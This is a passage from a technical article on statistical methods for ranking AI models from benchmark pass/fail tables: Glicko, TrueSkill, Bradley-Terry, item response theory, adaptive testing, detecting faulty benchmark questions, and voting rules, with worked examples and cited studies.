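$$\frac{1}{\text{RD}_i'^2} = \frac{1}{\text{RD}_i^2} + q^2\sum_j g(\text{RD}_j)^2E_{ij}(1-E_{ij}),$$

$$r_i' = r_i + q\,\text{RD}_i'^2\sum_j g(\text{RD}_j)(S_{ij}-E_{ij}).$$

In the first equation, each match adds information, which lowers the RD. The second equation has the same form as Elo's but replaces $K$ with $q\,\text{RD}_i'^2$, which shrinks as information builds up.

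All the updates in a period use the ratings from before that period, so the order in which the user lists the models has no effect, and A and B in the one-question example get the same rating. The order of the question-trials can still affect the ratings.

Glicko can also widen every RD between periods, by an amount set by a constant $c$, because a player may have improved or declined. Hariri and colleagues set $c = 0$, which is reasonable for models that don't change. The RD then only falls, so Glicko's step shrinks. With 20 closely matched models and ties as draws, the step falls below Elo's 0.05 after about 730 question-trials and reaches about 0.015 by the end of a contest. This shrinking step gives early and late results similar weight.

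### TrueSkill's beliefs

TrueSkill, published by Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel in 2006, describes each player's skill by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It assumes that performance varies around skill from match to match, with a standard deviation of $\beta$, and that the better performance wins. After a match, it computes

$$c = \sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_w^2+\sigma_l^2}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{c}, \qquad v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)},$$

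where $w$ and $l$ denote the winner and loser, $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $t$. The means then move apart:

$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v$$

An unexpected win makes $t$ negative and $v$ large, so the means move further. Both variances shrink by a factor that depends on the player's own $\sigma$:

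$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,v(v+t)\right)$$

With the usual settings, each player starts with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, and $\beta$ is 4.17. After one match between two new players, the winner's mean is 29.2, the loser's is 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2. Another setting, $\tau$, slightly increases $\sigma$ between rounds so that the system can follow changes in skill. Hariri and colleagues set it close to zero.

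Scorio applies this update to each match in turn, so the order of matches within a question-trial matters again. It ranks the models by $\mu$ and ignores $\sigma$.

### One answer, nineteen matches

Glicko and TrueSkill treat every match as separate evidence. That is roughly right for chess, where a player plays a new game against each opponent, but on a benchmark a model's one answer to a question is reused in its matches against every other model.

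The first question can distort the ratings. Suppose 20 new models answer it and only one passes. If ties count as draws, Glicko raises that model from 1500 to about 1965 and lowers the other 19 to about 1476. It also cuts the passing model's RD from 350 to 113, whereas a single match between two new players would cut it only to 290. One correct answer, which may have been lucky, produces a lead that corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1.

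TrueSkill reacts similarly. If it skips the ties, the model that passed wins 19 matches in a row against new opponents. Its mean rises from 25 to about 41, and its standard deviation falls from 8.3 to about 3.8.

Adding more questions corrects the exaggerated ratings, but the reported uncertainty stays too small. In the earlier example, 20 equally good models each pass half of their question-trials independently. After 2,400 question-trials with ties counted as draws, Glicko reports an RD of about 1.6. A model's accuracy varies randomly by about one percentage point, which is worth about 3.5 rating points, so the true uncertainty is about twice the reported RD. If the system skips ties, the reported RD is about 2.3 and the true uncertainty is about 6.9, three times as large.

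Adding models makes the RD understate the uncertainty even more. With 40 models in the pool and ties counted as draws, the RD would fall from 1.6 to about 1.1, even though no model had answered more questions. The true uncertainty would stay at about 3.5. These figures cover only random variation between repeated trials. A contest has just 30 questions, and the choice of questions adds uncertainty that neither system accounts for.

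The overconfidence comes partly from splitting each question-trial into pairs. The original TrueSkill can treat a game among many players as a single event in which each player has one performance. Scorio's version is a simplification, according to its documentation. To get reliable intervals, one can also ignore the reported deviations and bootstrap by resampling whole questions, as for the Bradley-Terry model.

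### When updating is worth it

These systems are most useful when results keep arriving. A chess federation can't ask all its members to replay their games whenever someone joins. With Elo, it stores only one number per player and can discard each result after using it. A newcomer gets a useful rating after a few games. Glicko and TrueSkill also record how uncertain each rating is, so a surprising result against a newcomer has little effect on an established player's rating. Old results lose influence as new ones arrive, which helps when players improve or decline.

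A site that collects preference votes has some of these needs, because new models appear every few weeks, votes arrive all day, and many pairs of models are never compared directly.

A complete response table has almost none of them. The models don't change between trial 1 and trial 80, so there is no reason to give trial 80 more weight. All the results are available together. For 20 models, a Bradley-Terry fit needs only the win counts for 190 pairs, so refitting it after adding a model is quick, and accuracy needs no refitting.

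Scorio's functions don't benefit from incremental updating, because each call takes the full table and gives every model the same starting rating. Adding a model means running the whole stream of matches again.

Updating ratings could still help if a company changes a model without changing its name. The order of repeated tests over several months would then matter, and a rating that discounts old results at a suitable rate could track the changes. Plotting the model's monthly accuracy would show these changes more directly.

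### A comparison on human votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares Elo, Glicko, the Bradley-Terry model and a Markov chain method, and finds that none is best by every measure. In the Markov chain method, imaginary voters move at random between models and tend to move towards winners. The data are people's preferences between pairs of answers, not passes and fails. One set, from Chatbot Arena, has 244,978 matches among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 matches per model. The other, SLAM, has 2,858 matches among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

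One test took sets of three models in which A beats B in most of their matches and B beats C, and measured how often the final ranking kept them in that order. A second test fitted the ratings to 75% of the matches, then used them to predict the rest. Its F1 score compares the predicted and actual number of wins for each pair, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
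|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley-Terry kept the order most often, but Elo predicted the Arena matches best. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's weaker predictions to uneven match counts and very one-sided records. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and Bradley-Terry overestimated its strength.

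Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against Elo because its results depended so much on $K$. On SLAM, it ranked some models differently with $K = 3$ and $K = 5$. In another experiment, with $K = 25$, they twice averaged the ratings over 10,000 shuffles, and the two averages put two models in opposite orders. That result alone is weak evidence against Elo, since any small remaining error can swap two models with nearly equal ratings. Elo's ranking on SLAM was also the least similar to a ranking by plain win rate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.98 or 0.99 for the other methods.

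They advise using Glicko for large, uneven sets of matches and Bradley-Terry for small, controlled ones. A response table is even more balanced than SLAM, where the four methods predicted about equally well, so Glicko's main advantage doesn't apply. On such a table, the simpler method of ranking by accuracy would score 100% on the test of keeping the order, because the model with more correct answers always wins most of the decisive matches between two models. Bradley-Terry would sometimes score lower. In the eight-question table, X beats Y and Y beats Z, but it ranks Y first.

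### A debate benchmark and its newcomer

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, chose TrueSkill so that adding a model would not change the scores already published. Their benchmark uses head-to-head debates instead of a table of passes and fails. One model defends the official answer to an exam question, and another argues for a different answer. A third model, which is not shown the official answer, picks the winner. Each pair of the eleven models debated each of 50 questions twice, switching sides, for a total of 5,500 debates.

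Cao and Zhao then added a twelfth model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on the test questions. The Bradley-Terry score of the leader, DeepSeek V3, rose from 1963 to 1981, while its TrueSkill score fell from 492.0 to 489.4. They concluded that TrueSkill is more stable.

Most of the Bradley-Terry change comes from fixing the average score at 1500 both before and after the new model is added. The new model scored 1244, so the other scores had to rise to maintain that average. Nine of the eleven rose by 23 or 24 points, leaving the gaps between them almost unchanged. Fixing one model's score instead of the average would have removed most of the movement.

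The two scales also differ in width, and relative to that width, TrueSkill was no more stable than Bradley-Terry. The Bradley-Terry scores of the original models spread over 948 points, and no gap between two of them changed by more than 10 points, or 1.1% of the spread. The TrueSkill scores spread over 210 points, and the largest change in a gap was 3.0 points, or 1.4%.

Neither system changed the order of the original eleven models, which was also their order by number of debates won. Bradley-Terry was certain to match the order by wins, because every pair had the same number of debates and none ended in a tie. TrueSkill could be more useful if later models debate only a few of the others, as Cao and Zhao intend, but their test with the twelfth model doesn't show that TrueSkill handles new models better than Bradley-Terry.

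## Estimating model ability and question difficulty together

Bradley-Terry and the rating systems describe only the AI models. Item response theory also describes the questions, and it works directly from passes and fails, without matches.

### The Rasch model and its extensions

The simplest version is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and question $m$ has difficulty $b_m$, the chance of a pass is

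$$P_{im} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_m)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. These probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the question as the model's opponent and a wrong answer counted as a win for the question.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $\alpha_m$, which measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones:

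$$P_{im} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m(\theta_i-b_m)}}$$

If one model's ability is one unit above a question's difficulty and another's is one unit below, they pass 62% and 38% of the time when $\alpha_m = 0.5$, and 95% and 5% when $\alpha_m = 3$.

The three-parameter model adds a floor $\gamma_m$ for lucky guesses:

$$P_{im} = \gamma_m + \frac{1-\gamma_m}{1+e^{-\alpha_m(\theta_i-b_m)}}$$

The floor may be near 0.25 on a multiple-choice question with four options and should be near zero on a contest problem whose answer could be any of a thousand whole numbers. Some researchers also add a ceiling below 1, because even an excellent model may fail a question that is ambiguous or has a wrong answer key.

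### Fitted abilities and the number of correct answers

Joint maximum likelihood searches for the abilities and the question parameters together. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, write the two-parameter likelihood for repeated trials. If model $i$ passes question $m$ on $c_{im}$ of $N$ trials, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to its ability is zero when

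$$\sum_m \alpha_m c_{im} = N\sum_m \alpha_m P_{im}.$$

In the Rasch model every $\alpha_m$ is 1, so the left side is the AI model's number of passes and the right side is its expected number of passes. In a complete table, all the AI models face the same questions, and the expected number rises with ability. An AI model with more passes therefore always gets a higher ability estimate, so the Rasch ranking is the same as the ranking by accuracy.

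In the four-model example, every model passes question 1 both times, so its estimated difficulty falls without limit and the question drops out. Fitting the other four questions, with the average ability set to zero, gives:

| Model | Passes on questions 2 to 5 | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 2.7 |
| B | 4 of 8 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 of 8 | −1.1 |
| D | 1 of 8 | −2.4 |

Questions 2 to 5 have difficulties of about −1.9, −0.1, 1.9 and 3.1. These values are useful for describing the questions, but they do not change the order of the models.

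Real data fit this result. On one of the four contests, Hariri and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.997 between the rankings from accuracy and from a Rasch fit that averages over a range of possible abilities. With 20 models, tau-b takes this value when the two rankings agree except for one pair that only one of them ties.

The two-parameter model ranks AI models by the sum of the discriminations of the questions they answer correctly. Suppose three questions have discriminations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. An AI model that answers only the first correctly scores 2. It ranks above one that answers only the other two correctly, which scores 1 despite having more correct answers.

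In both the Rasch model and the two-parameter model, two questions with the same discrimination carry the same weight, however hard they are. A common argument for item response theory is that a pass on a hard question should count for more, but neither model does this.

The three-parameter model can even favour easier questions. Setting the slope of its log-likelihood to zero shows that each pass has the weight

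$$\alpha_m\,\frac{P_{im}-\gamma_m}{(1-\gamma_m)\,P_{im}}.$$

With a guessing floor of 0.25, a pass counts for 96% of $\alpha_m$ if the model had a 90% chance of passing, but only 22% if it had a 30% chance. A weak model's pass on a very hard question counts for little because it was probably a guess. Inverse-difficulty weighting instead gives that pass more weight than a pass on an easy question.

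The case for unequal weights is that some questions are more informative than others. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that questions should get more weight if they separate models well and less if their answers have leaked into training data. But the weights depend on each question's discrimination, which is estimated from the same table of right and wrong answers as the models' abilities. A question gets a high discrimination if the models that pass it also do well on the rest of the benchmark. A few questions that test a skill the others don't require can therefore get low weights, even if the skill is important. Accuracy avoids this problem because its weights are fixed in advance.

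### Why difficulty cancels in decisive matches

The Rasch model also explains when a Bradley-Terry fit to decisive matches is justified. Suppose models $i$ and $j$ answer question $m$ independently. The chance that $i$ passes and $j$ fails is

$$P_{im}(1-P_{jm}) = \frac{e^{\theta_i-b_m}}{(1+e^{\theta_i-b_m})(1+e^{\theta_j-b_m})}.$$

The chance of the opposite result has the same denominator, with $e^{\theta_j-b_m}$ on top. Given that exactly one of them passes, the chance that it is $i$ is therefore

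$$\frac{e^{\theta_i-b_m}}{e^{\theta_i-b_m}+e^{\theta_j-b_m}} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The difficulty cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry model with $e^{\theta_i}$ as the strength. In *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, Yang and Ma (2024) prove the same result with the roles of test-taker and question swapped. When one person answers two questions and gets exactly one right, the person's ability cancels and the comparison between the questions follows the Bradley-Terry model.

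Joint fitting exaggerates the gaps between models, and removing the difficulties corrects this. With two models and one trial, the joint fit places each decisive question's difficulty halfway between the two abilities. The stronger model's advantage over the question is then only half the gap between the models, so the estimated gap has to be twice the true one to match the wins. If one model wins three quarters of the decisive matches, Bradley-Terry estimates a gap of 1.1 and the joint fit estimates 2.2. The error shrinks with more models or more trials, and it does not change the models' order. In the four-model example, the joint fit puts A and D 5.0 units apart, and Bradley-Terry puts them about 4.3 apart.

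The derivation covers one pair at a time, and the matches in a fit to all pairs are still not independent. Yang and Ma solve the corresponding problem for questions by pairing responses at random and using each response only once. With 20 AI models, their method would split the models into ten random pairs on each question-trial. A contest with 2,400 question-trials would then supply 24,000 matches instead of 456,000. Under the Rasch model, the results of the decisive matches would be independent, so the usual formulas would give valid intervals.

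Using each answer once discards some information, so Yang and Ma also repeat the random pairing and average the estimates. In simulations with 10,000 people who each answered about five of 50 questions, averaging over many pairings was at least as accurate as fitting all possible pairs.

Fitting Bradley-Terry to decisive matches therefore makes sense if one ability per model is enough, all questions discriminate equally well, guessing is negligible and the models answer independently. If questions differ in discrimination, the odds that model $i$ beats model $j$ on question $m$ become $e^{\alpha_m(\theta_i-\theta_j)}$. Difficulty still cancels, but the odds now vary with each question's discrimination $\alpha_m$.

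When these assumptions hold, Bradley-Terry and accuracy rank models in the same order given enough data. If the two rankings still disagree no matter how much data there is, at least one assumption is false.

The eight-question table illustrates such a failure. Under the Rasch model, the odds that X beats Z equal the odds that X beats Y times the odds that Y beats Z. X beats Y by 3 to 2 and Y beats Z by 3 to 0, so X should never lose a decisive match to Z, but it loses two of their eight decisive matches. In real data, a disagreement between two nearly equal models may still be due to chance, even after 80 trials. A disagreement that persists doesn't show which assumption failed, and agreement doesn't prove that all the assumptions hold.

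### Incomplete tables

Item response theory has its clearest advantage over accuracy when models answer different questions. Suppose model A answers only a hard set of questions and passes half, while model B answers only an easy set and passes 70%. Results from other models that took both sets show that the hard questions are 2 units harder. If the questions within each set are equally hard, A's ability is 2 units above the difficulty of the easy questions, and B's is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ units above it. A is the stronger model despite its lower accuracy.

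This comparison depends on the models that took both sets. Without them, or a longer chain of overlaps, we can't tell from the data whether B is better or faced easier questions. A question also helps compare models only if at least two of them answered it.

The two-parameter model can be difficult to fit to large tables of results. Qu and colleagues fitted it to results for 2,211 language models on six benchmarks with 541 to 12,032 questions each. A widely used package, mirt, failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks. Their algorithm ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, and it also performed well in simulations with different amounts and patterns of missing results.

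The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It uses each model's overall score on a benchmark rather than its results on individual questions.

### Questions with known ratings

Competitive programming offers questions whose difficulty is already known. Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates its problems on the same Elo scale as its human contestants. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) treats each language model as a virtual contestant on this scale and uses Elo's expected-score formula, with each problem as the opponent, to calculate the model's chance of solving it.

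This is the Rasch model in other units, where one unit of ability equals about 174 rating points. The difficulties are fixed, so the only unknown is the AI model's rating. A tester can rate one model without testing others, and adding a new model doesn't change the existing ratings.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 584 contest problems and estimated each language model's rating from which problems it passed or failed and the problems' official difficulty ratings, with a normal prior on the model's rating. The highest-rated model in the paper's table, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, scored 2116, which placed it in the top 1.5% of human contestants, though far stronger models have appeared since.

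If every model attempts the same problems, this method also ranks them by the number solved, because the difficulties are the same for all. But the published ratings are 821 for Qwen-Max and 617 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although each solved 14.1% of the easy problems and none of the medium or hard ones. The ratings must depend on something besides these percentages, perhaps a different set of problems.

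*CodeElo* (2025) uses people as the opponents. It tested 33 models on 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests and worked out where each model would have finished among the rated contestants. It then gave each model the rating that would predict that place. OpenAI's o1-mini came first with 1578, ahead of nearly 90% of the human participants.

Both methods make scores easy to interpret, but they assume that problems are hard for AI models in the same way as for people, and Zheng and colleagues found otherwise. The ratings of the models they tested varied more between types of problem than people's ratings did. On interactive problems, where a program exchanges messages with the judging software, o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500, so its overall rating depends heavily on the mix of problems.

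### Choosing questions during the test

Once the difficulties are known, a tester can choose each question to suit the model. This is adaptive testing. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, explain the usual rule, which picks the question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer reveals about ability. If $\alpha$ is the same for every question, the information and the resulting standard error are

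$$I_m = \alpha^2 P_m(1-P_m), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_m I_m}}.$$

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of passing it. In the Rasch model, each such question provides 0.25 units of information, so 45 of them reduce the standard error of the ability estimate to 0.3 logits. If the model has a 95% chance of passing each question, the same precision requires 234 questions.

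Adaptive testing gives a strong model harder questions than a weak one, so each answers about half of its questions correctly. Their accuracy therefore can't be used to rank them, and a ranking has to use their estimated abilities instead.

Balkır and colleagues apply the method to graded scores, such as the quality of a translation, so their results are only indirect evidence about passes and fails. They ran 21 models on five benchmarks, estimated question difficulty from 17 of them and ranked the other four, then repeated this with different groups. Their procedure gives most questions to neighbouring models whose order is still uncertain. With 2% of all evaluations, the average Kendall correlation with the full ranking was 0.75, compared with about 0.62 for the same number of evaluations on random questions. For four models, 0.75 means that fewer than one of the six pairs was in the wrong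 order on average.

The 2% figure excludes the work of estimating the difficulties, which requires first running many models on every question. Balkır and colleagues calculate that adaptive testing makes up for this initial work after about 70 model evaluations. It therefore suits an organisation that tests many models on the same questions over time. It can't reduce the work for someone who already has a complete table of results.

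### Finding faulty questions

When a question's answer key is wrong, strong models fail the question more often than weak ones do, which unfairly lowers their accuracy. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses this pattern to search for errors.

Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Three benchmarks contain mathematics or science questions. In the other four, models choose the best of several responses to a prompt, and each choice is marked right or wrong against a fixed key. After dropping uninformative questions, such as those on which all the models gave the same answer, they estimated each model's ability. They then fitted each question's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the curve with the ceiling at 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match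 the key, and the method flags the question.

It flagged 874 questions. About 81% of them had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no clear answer, 95% had a wrong key. In one example, the response that the key marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

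Much of the benefit doesn't require the full method, since counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. The percentages rely on judgments by GPT-5.4 because people couldn't check 20,000 questions by hand. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though removing it left precision in the top 100 at 98%. Errors that GPT-5.4 shares with other strong models would still make the method look better than it is.

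The method needs many models. Precision in the top 100 was 97% with 57 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. It can also flag a good question if weak models guess at random while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review.

The same fit can reveal models with suspicious results. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged answer keys on preference questions, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. In either case, its accuracy would overstate its skill.

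A benchmark's maintainers can use item response theory to find faulty questions, correct or remove them, and still rank the models by accuracy on the resulting set rather than by estimated ability.

### What the extra parameters cost

Each added parameter must be estimated from the same limited data. Takayama and Shimizu point out that the precision of the question parameters depends mainly on the number of different models. Asking one model the same question again measures that model more precisely but doesn't add another model to the sample. In a contest with 20 models and 80 trials, each question's discrimination is still estimated from 20 models.

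In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated four parameters (difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling) for each of 41,871 questions in 11 benchmarks. They used the answers of only 12 models, so each question's estimates came from at most 12 right-or-wrong marks. Their neural-network fit correctly predicted 80% of the marks they had held back, compared with 72% for ordinary maximum likelihood.

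Zhou and colleagues then selected the 1,000 questions with the most Fisher information and checked whether they ranked models the way people's preference votes did. With the weakest models left out, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.238 using all the questions and 0.905 using the selected ones. Using 1,000 random questions gave no higher a correlation than using all of them.

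The improvement is less impressive when counted in pairs of models. The reported correlations are consistent with a comparison of seven models, or 21 pairs. The full set put 13 of those pairs in the same order as the votes, and the selected questions put 20. When weaker models brought the total to ten, the selection corrected just one more pair out of 45. The answers used to select the questions also came from the models being ranked, and people's votes are not a direct test of correctness. A larger group of new models would be a much better test.

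Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared the one-, two- and three-parameter item response models on more data. They tested 102 AI models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 AI models on 400 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in seven languages. They fitted all three item response models separately to each language, and to each of six subject areas within MMLU.

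If a parameter describes something lasting about a question, translating the question shouldn't change it much. In the three-parameter fit to MGSM, agreement between languages was 0.52 for difficulty, 0.41 for guessing and 0.18 for discrimination, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the questions are ranked identically. Within a language, estimates from two halves of the models agreed well, so fitting noise probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement between languages.

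Dhar and colleagues also tested whether half of the questions could reproduce the ranking of models by their accuracy on the full set. They used 80% of the models to choose the most informative half and checked the ranking of the other 20%. The table shows the median rank correlations.

| How the half was chosen | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter model | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Two-parameter model | 0.95 | 0.83 |
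| Three-parameter model | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| At random | about 0.96 | about 0.7 |

On MMLU, the questions chosen using the more complex models were worse, and those chosen using the three-parameter model were no better than chance. The target was accuracy, which favours methods that stay close to accuracy, so the test can't show that discrimination weights are wrong for every purpose. It is evidence against using them to shorten a benchmark when the aim is to keep its accuracy ranking.

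Even the one-parameter model's success may have little to do with item response theory. Dhar and colleagues chose questions in one language and used them in another. Selecting questions by the average share of models that answered correctly worked as well as selecting them with the one-parameter model, with correlations of 0.954 and 0.949 on MGSM, and 0.879 and 0.877 on MMLU.

### Whether one ability is enough

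The statistical models so far give each AI model a single ability, so even when questions differ in discrimination, the AI model with the higher ability must have the better chance on every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible alternative in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, using results from 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

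Their method places every model and question on a two-dimensional map. If $z_i$ and $w_m$ are the positions of model $i$ and question $m$, the log-odds of a pass are

$$\ln\frac{P_{im}}{1-P_{im}} = \theta_i - b_m - \lVert z_i-w_m\rVert.$$

The last term is the distance between the model and the question. A model does better on nearby questions than its ability alone would predict, so two models with the same ability can do well on different questions.

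Two models in the study gave 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions, or 37% of the total, exactly one of them was correct. That disagreement alone doesn't rule out a single scale, because if all the questions were equally hard and the two models answered independently, they would differ on about 49%.

On Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task, the model BgGPT passed all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and failed all 128 whose answer was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Each passed about half of the task, so a single scale would rate them as nearly equal, even though they never passed the same question. Their scores reflect a bias toward one answer more than skill at the task.

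Luo and colleagues also checked whether the map improves predictions. For 100 of the models, they hid about a tenth of the marks and fitted the rest, repeating this ten times. The fit without the map already allowed each model to do better or worse depending on the task and the correct answer. Adding the map lowered the average prediction error, measured by log loss, from 0.354 to 0.332, which raised the typical probability given to the actual result from about 70.2% to 71.7%. The gain is small but appeared in all ten repeats, so a single ability leaves out real differences between models.

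Ranking is harder with more dimensions because someone must decide which differences should count. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost because it tended to do better when particular answers were correct. Removing this effect from the scores moved the typical model 61 places out of 1,348. In the pair separated by 14 correct answers, one model fell from 396th to 814th and the other rose from 344th to 97th.

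A separate experiment with 17 models gives a reason for caution about removing answer preferences. The models were ranked once on answers given as an option's letter and once on answers given as its full text. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98 before any correction. Correcting the letter-based scores for each model's letter preferences lowered the correlation to 0.88.

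## Treating each question as a voter

Voting rules treat each question as a voter whose ballot ranks the models by how many trials they pass. They combine the ballots into one ranking without estimating strengths or abilities. If three models pass a question on 9, 8 and 1 of 10 trials, its ballot ranks them first, second and third. Models with equal counts tie.

### Five voting rules

In this example, models F, G and H attempt five questions ten times each. The cells show the number of passes.

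| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 33 of 50 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 20 of 50 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 28 of 50 |

Accuracy ranks the models F, H, G. The ballots from questions 1 to 3 rank them G, F, H, and those from questions 4 and 5 rank them F, H, G.

Borda's rule gives a model one point for every rival below it on a ballot and half a point for every rival level with it. If $r_{im}$ is model $i$'s place on question $m$, averaged over ties, its score is

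$$\text{Borda}_i = \sum_{m=1}^{M} (L - r_{im}).$$

F gets 7 points, G gets 6 and H gets 2.

Nanson's rule applies Borda repeatedly. Each round removes the models with below-average scores and recounts the ballots without them. The average here is 5, so the first round removes H. G then beats F by 3 points to 2 and wins.

Copeland, minimax and Kemeny-Young compare the models in pairs. Let $V_{ij}$ be the number of questions on which $i$ passes more trials than $j$. G beats both F and H by 3 questions to 2, and F beats H by 5 to 0.

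Copeland's score is the number of rivals a model beats minus the number that beat it, which gives G 2, F 0 and H −2. Minimax looks only at a model's worst defeat:

$$\text{minimax}_i = -\max_{j \neq i}\,\max(0,\; V_{ji}-V_{ij})$$

G has no defeats and scores 0. F loses to G by one question and scores −1, and H loses to F by five and scores −5.

Kemeny-Young searches for the order that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots. The order G, F, H agrees with 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 of the 15 preferences, compared with 9 for the accuracy order. The search takes a lot of computation because 20 models have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders. In Hariri and colleagues' timing tests with eight models, Kemeny-Young took about 0.4 seconds, while Borda took less than 0.002 seconds.

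| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | F, H, G |
| Borda | F, G, H |
| Nanson, Copeland, minimax, Kemeny-Young | G, F, H |

Four of the five rules put the least accurate model first. G beats F by one pass in ten on three questions and loses by eight on the other two, but each question counts as one vote. The narrow wins could easily be luck. If two models each pass half the time, the gap between their pass counts over ten trials has a standard deviation of about 2.2.

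### Why one trial usually gives the accuracy order

With a single trial per question, a ballot can only rank passing models above failing ones. A model's Borda score is then its wins plus half its ties. A pass earns $L/2$ more points than a fail on every question, regardless of difficulty, so ranking by Borda score always matches ranking by accuracy, as shown earlier for Bradley-Terry with half-wins.

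This result depends on splitting points evenly among tied models. If each tied model instead received the points for the lowest place in the tie, a pass on a question that $k$ models pass would earn $L-k$ points and a fail would earn none, so passes on hard questions would count for more. Scorio lets users choose the tie rule for Nanson.

For the pairwise rules, when $N=1$, the margin $V_{ij}-V_{ji}$ is the number of correct answers from model $i$ minus the number from model $j$. The more accurate model wins every pairing, so Copeland ranks the models by accuracy. Minimax gives the same order because each model's worst defeat is against the most accurate model, and less accurate models lose to it by more. Kemeny-Young also ranks the models by accuracy, because that order agrees with the majority on every pair, but it may put models with equal accuracy in either order.

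Nanson is a partial exception. Its first round removes all models with below-average accuracy, and it doesn't rank models that leave in the same round, so it puts many models into a few tied groups but never reverses the accuracy order. Hariri and colleagues pooled their four contests and compared single-trial rankings with the reference ranking. Borda, Copeland and most versions of minimax matched accuracy's average tau-b of 0.865, while Nanson's was 0.807.

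### What more trials add

More trials produce fewer ties, but a ballot still records only which models passed more often, not by how much. Suppose 15 of 20 models pass an easy question on all 80 trials, a sixteenth passes 79 times, and the other four pass less often. The sixteenth model gets 4 Borda points. With one more pass, it would have tied for first and received 11.5. With only 40 passes, it would still get 4 points, as long as the other four models had fewer.

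More trials make each ballot more likely to rank the models by their true chances of passing, but the voting rules can still rank the models differently than accuracy does. If the pass rates in the example with F, G and H are the true ones, extra trials only make it more certain that G wins under Copeland.

Some rules also leave out much of the information in the ballots. Minimax uses only one defeat per model, and its ranking was among the furthest from the accuracy ranking in the 80-trial results of Hariri and colleagues. Majority Judgment, another rule in Scorio, treats the pass counts as grades and ranks models by their median. The medians are 6 for G, 5 for F and 4 for H, so G wins again despite failing almost every attempt at questions 4 and 5.

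### HodgeRank, Nash averaging and PageRank

Other methods use a graph in which each model is a point and each line between two models records the result of their matches. In Scorio's usual versions, a tie counts as half a win for each side, so model $i$'s winning margin over $j$ equals their difference in accuracy, $a_i-a_j$.

HodgeRank looks for scores $s_i$ whose differences match these margins as closely as possible:

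$$\min_s \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\bigl[(s_i-s_j)-(a_i-a_j)\bigr]^2$$

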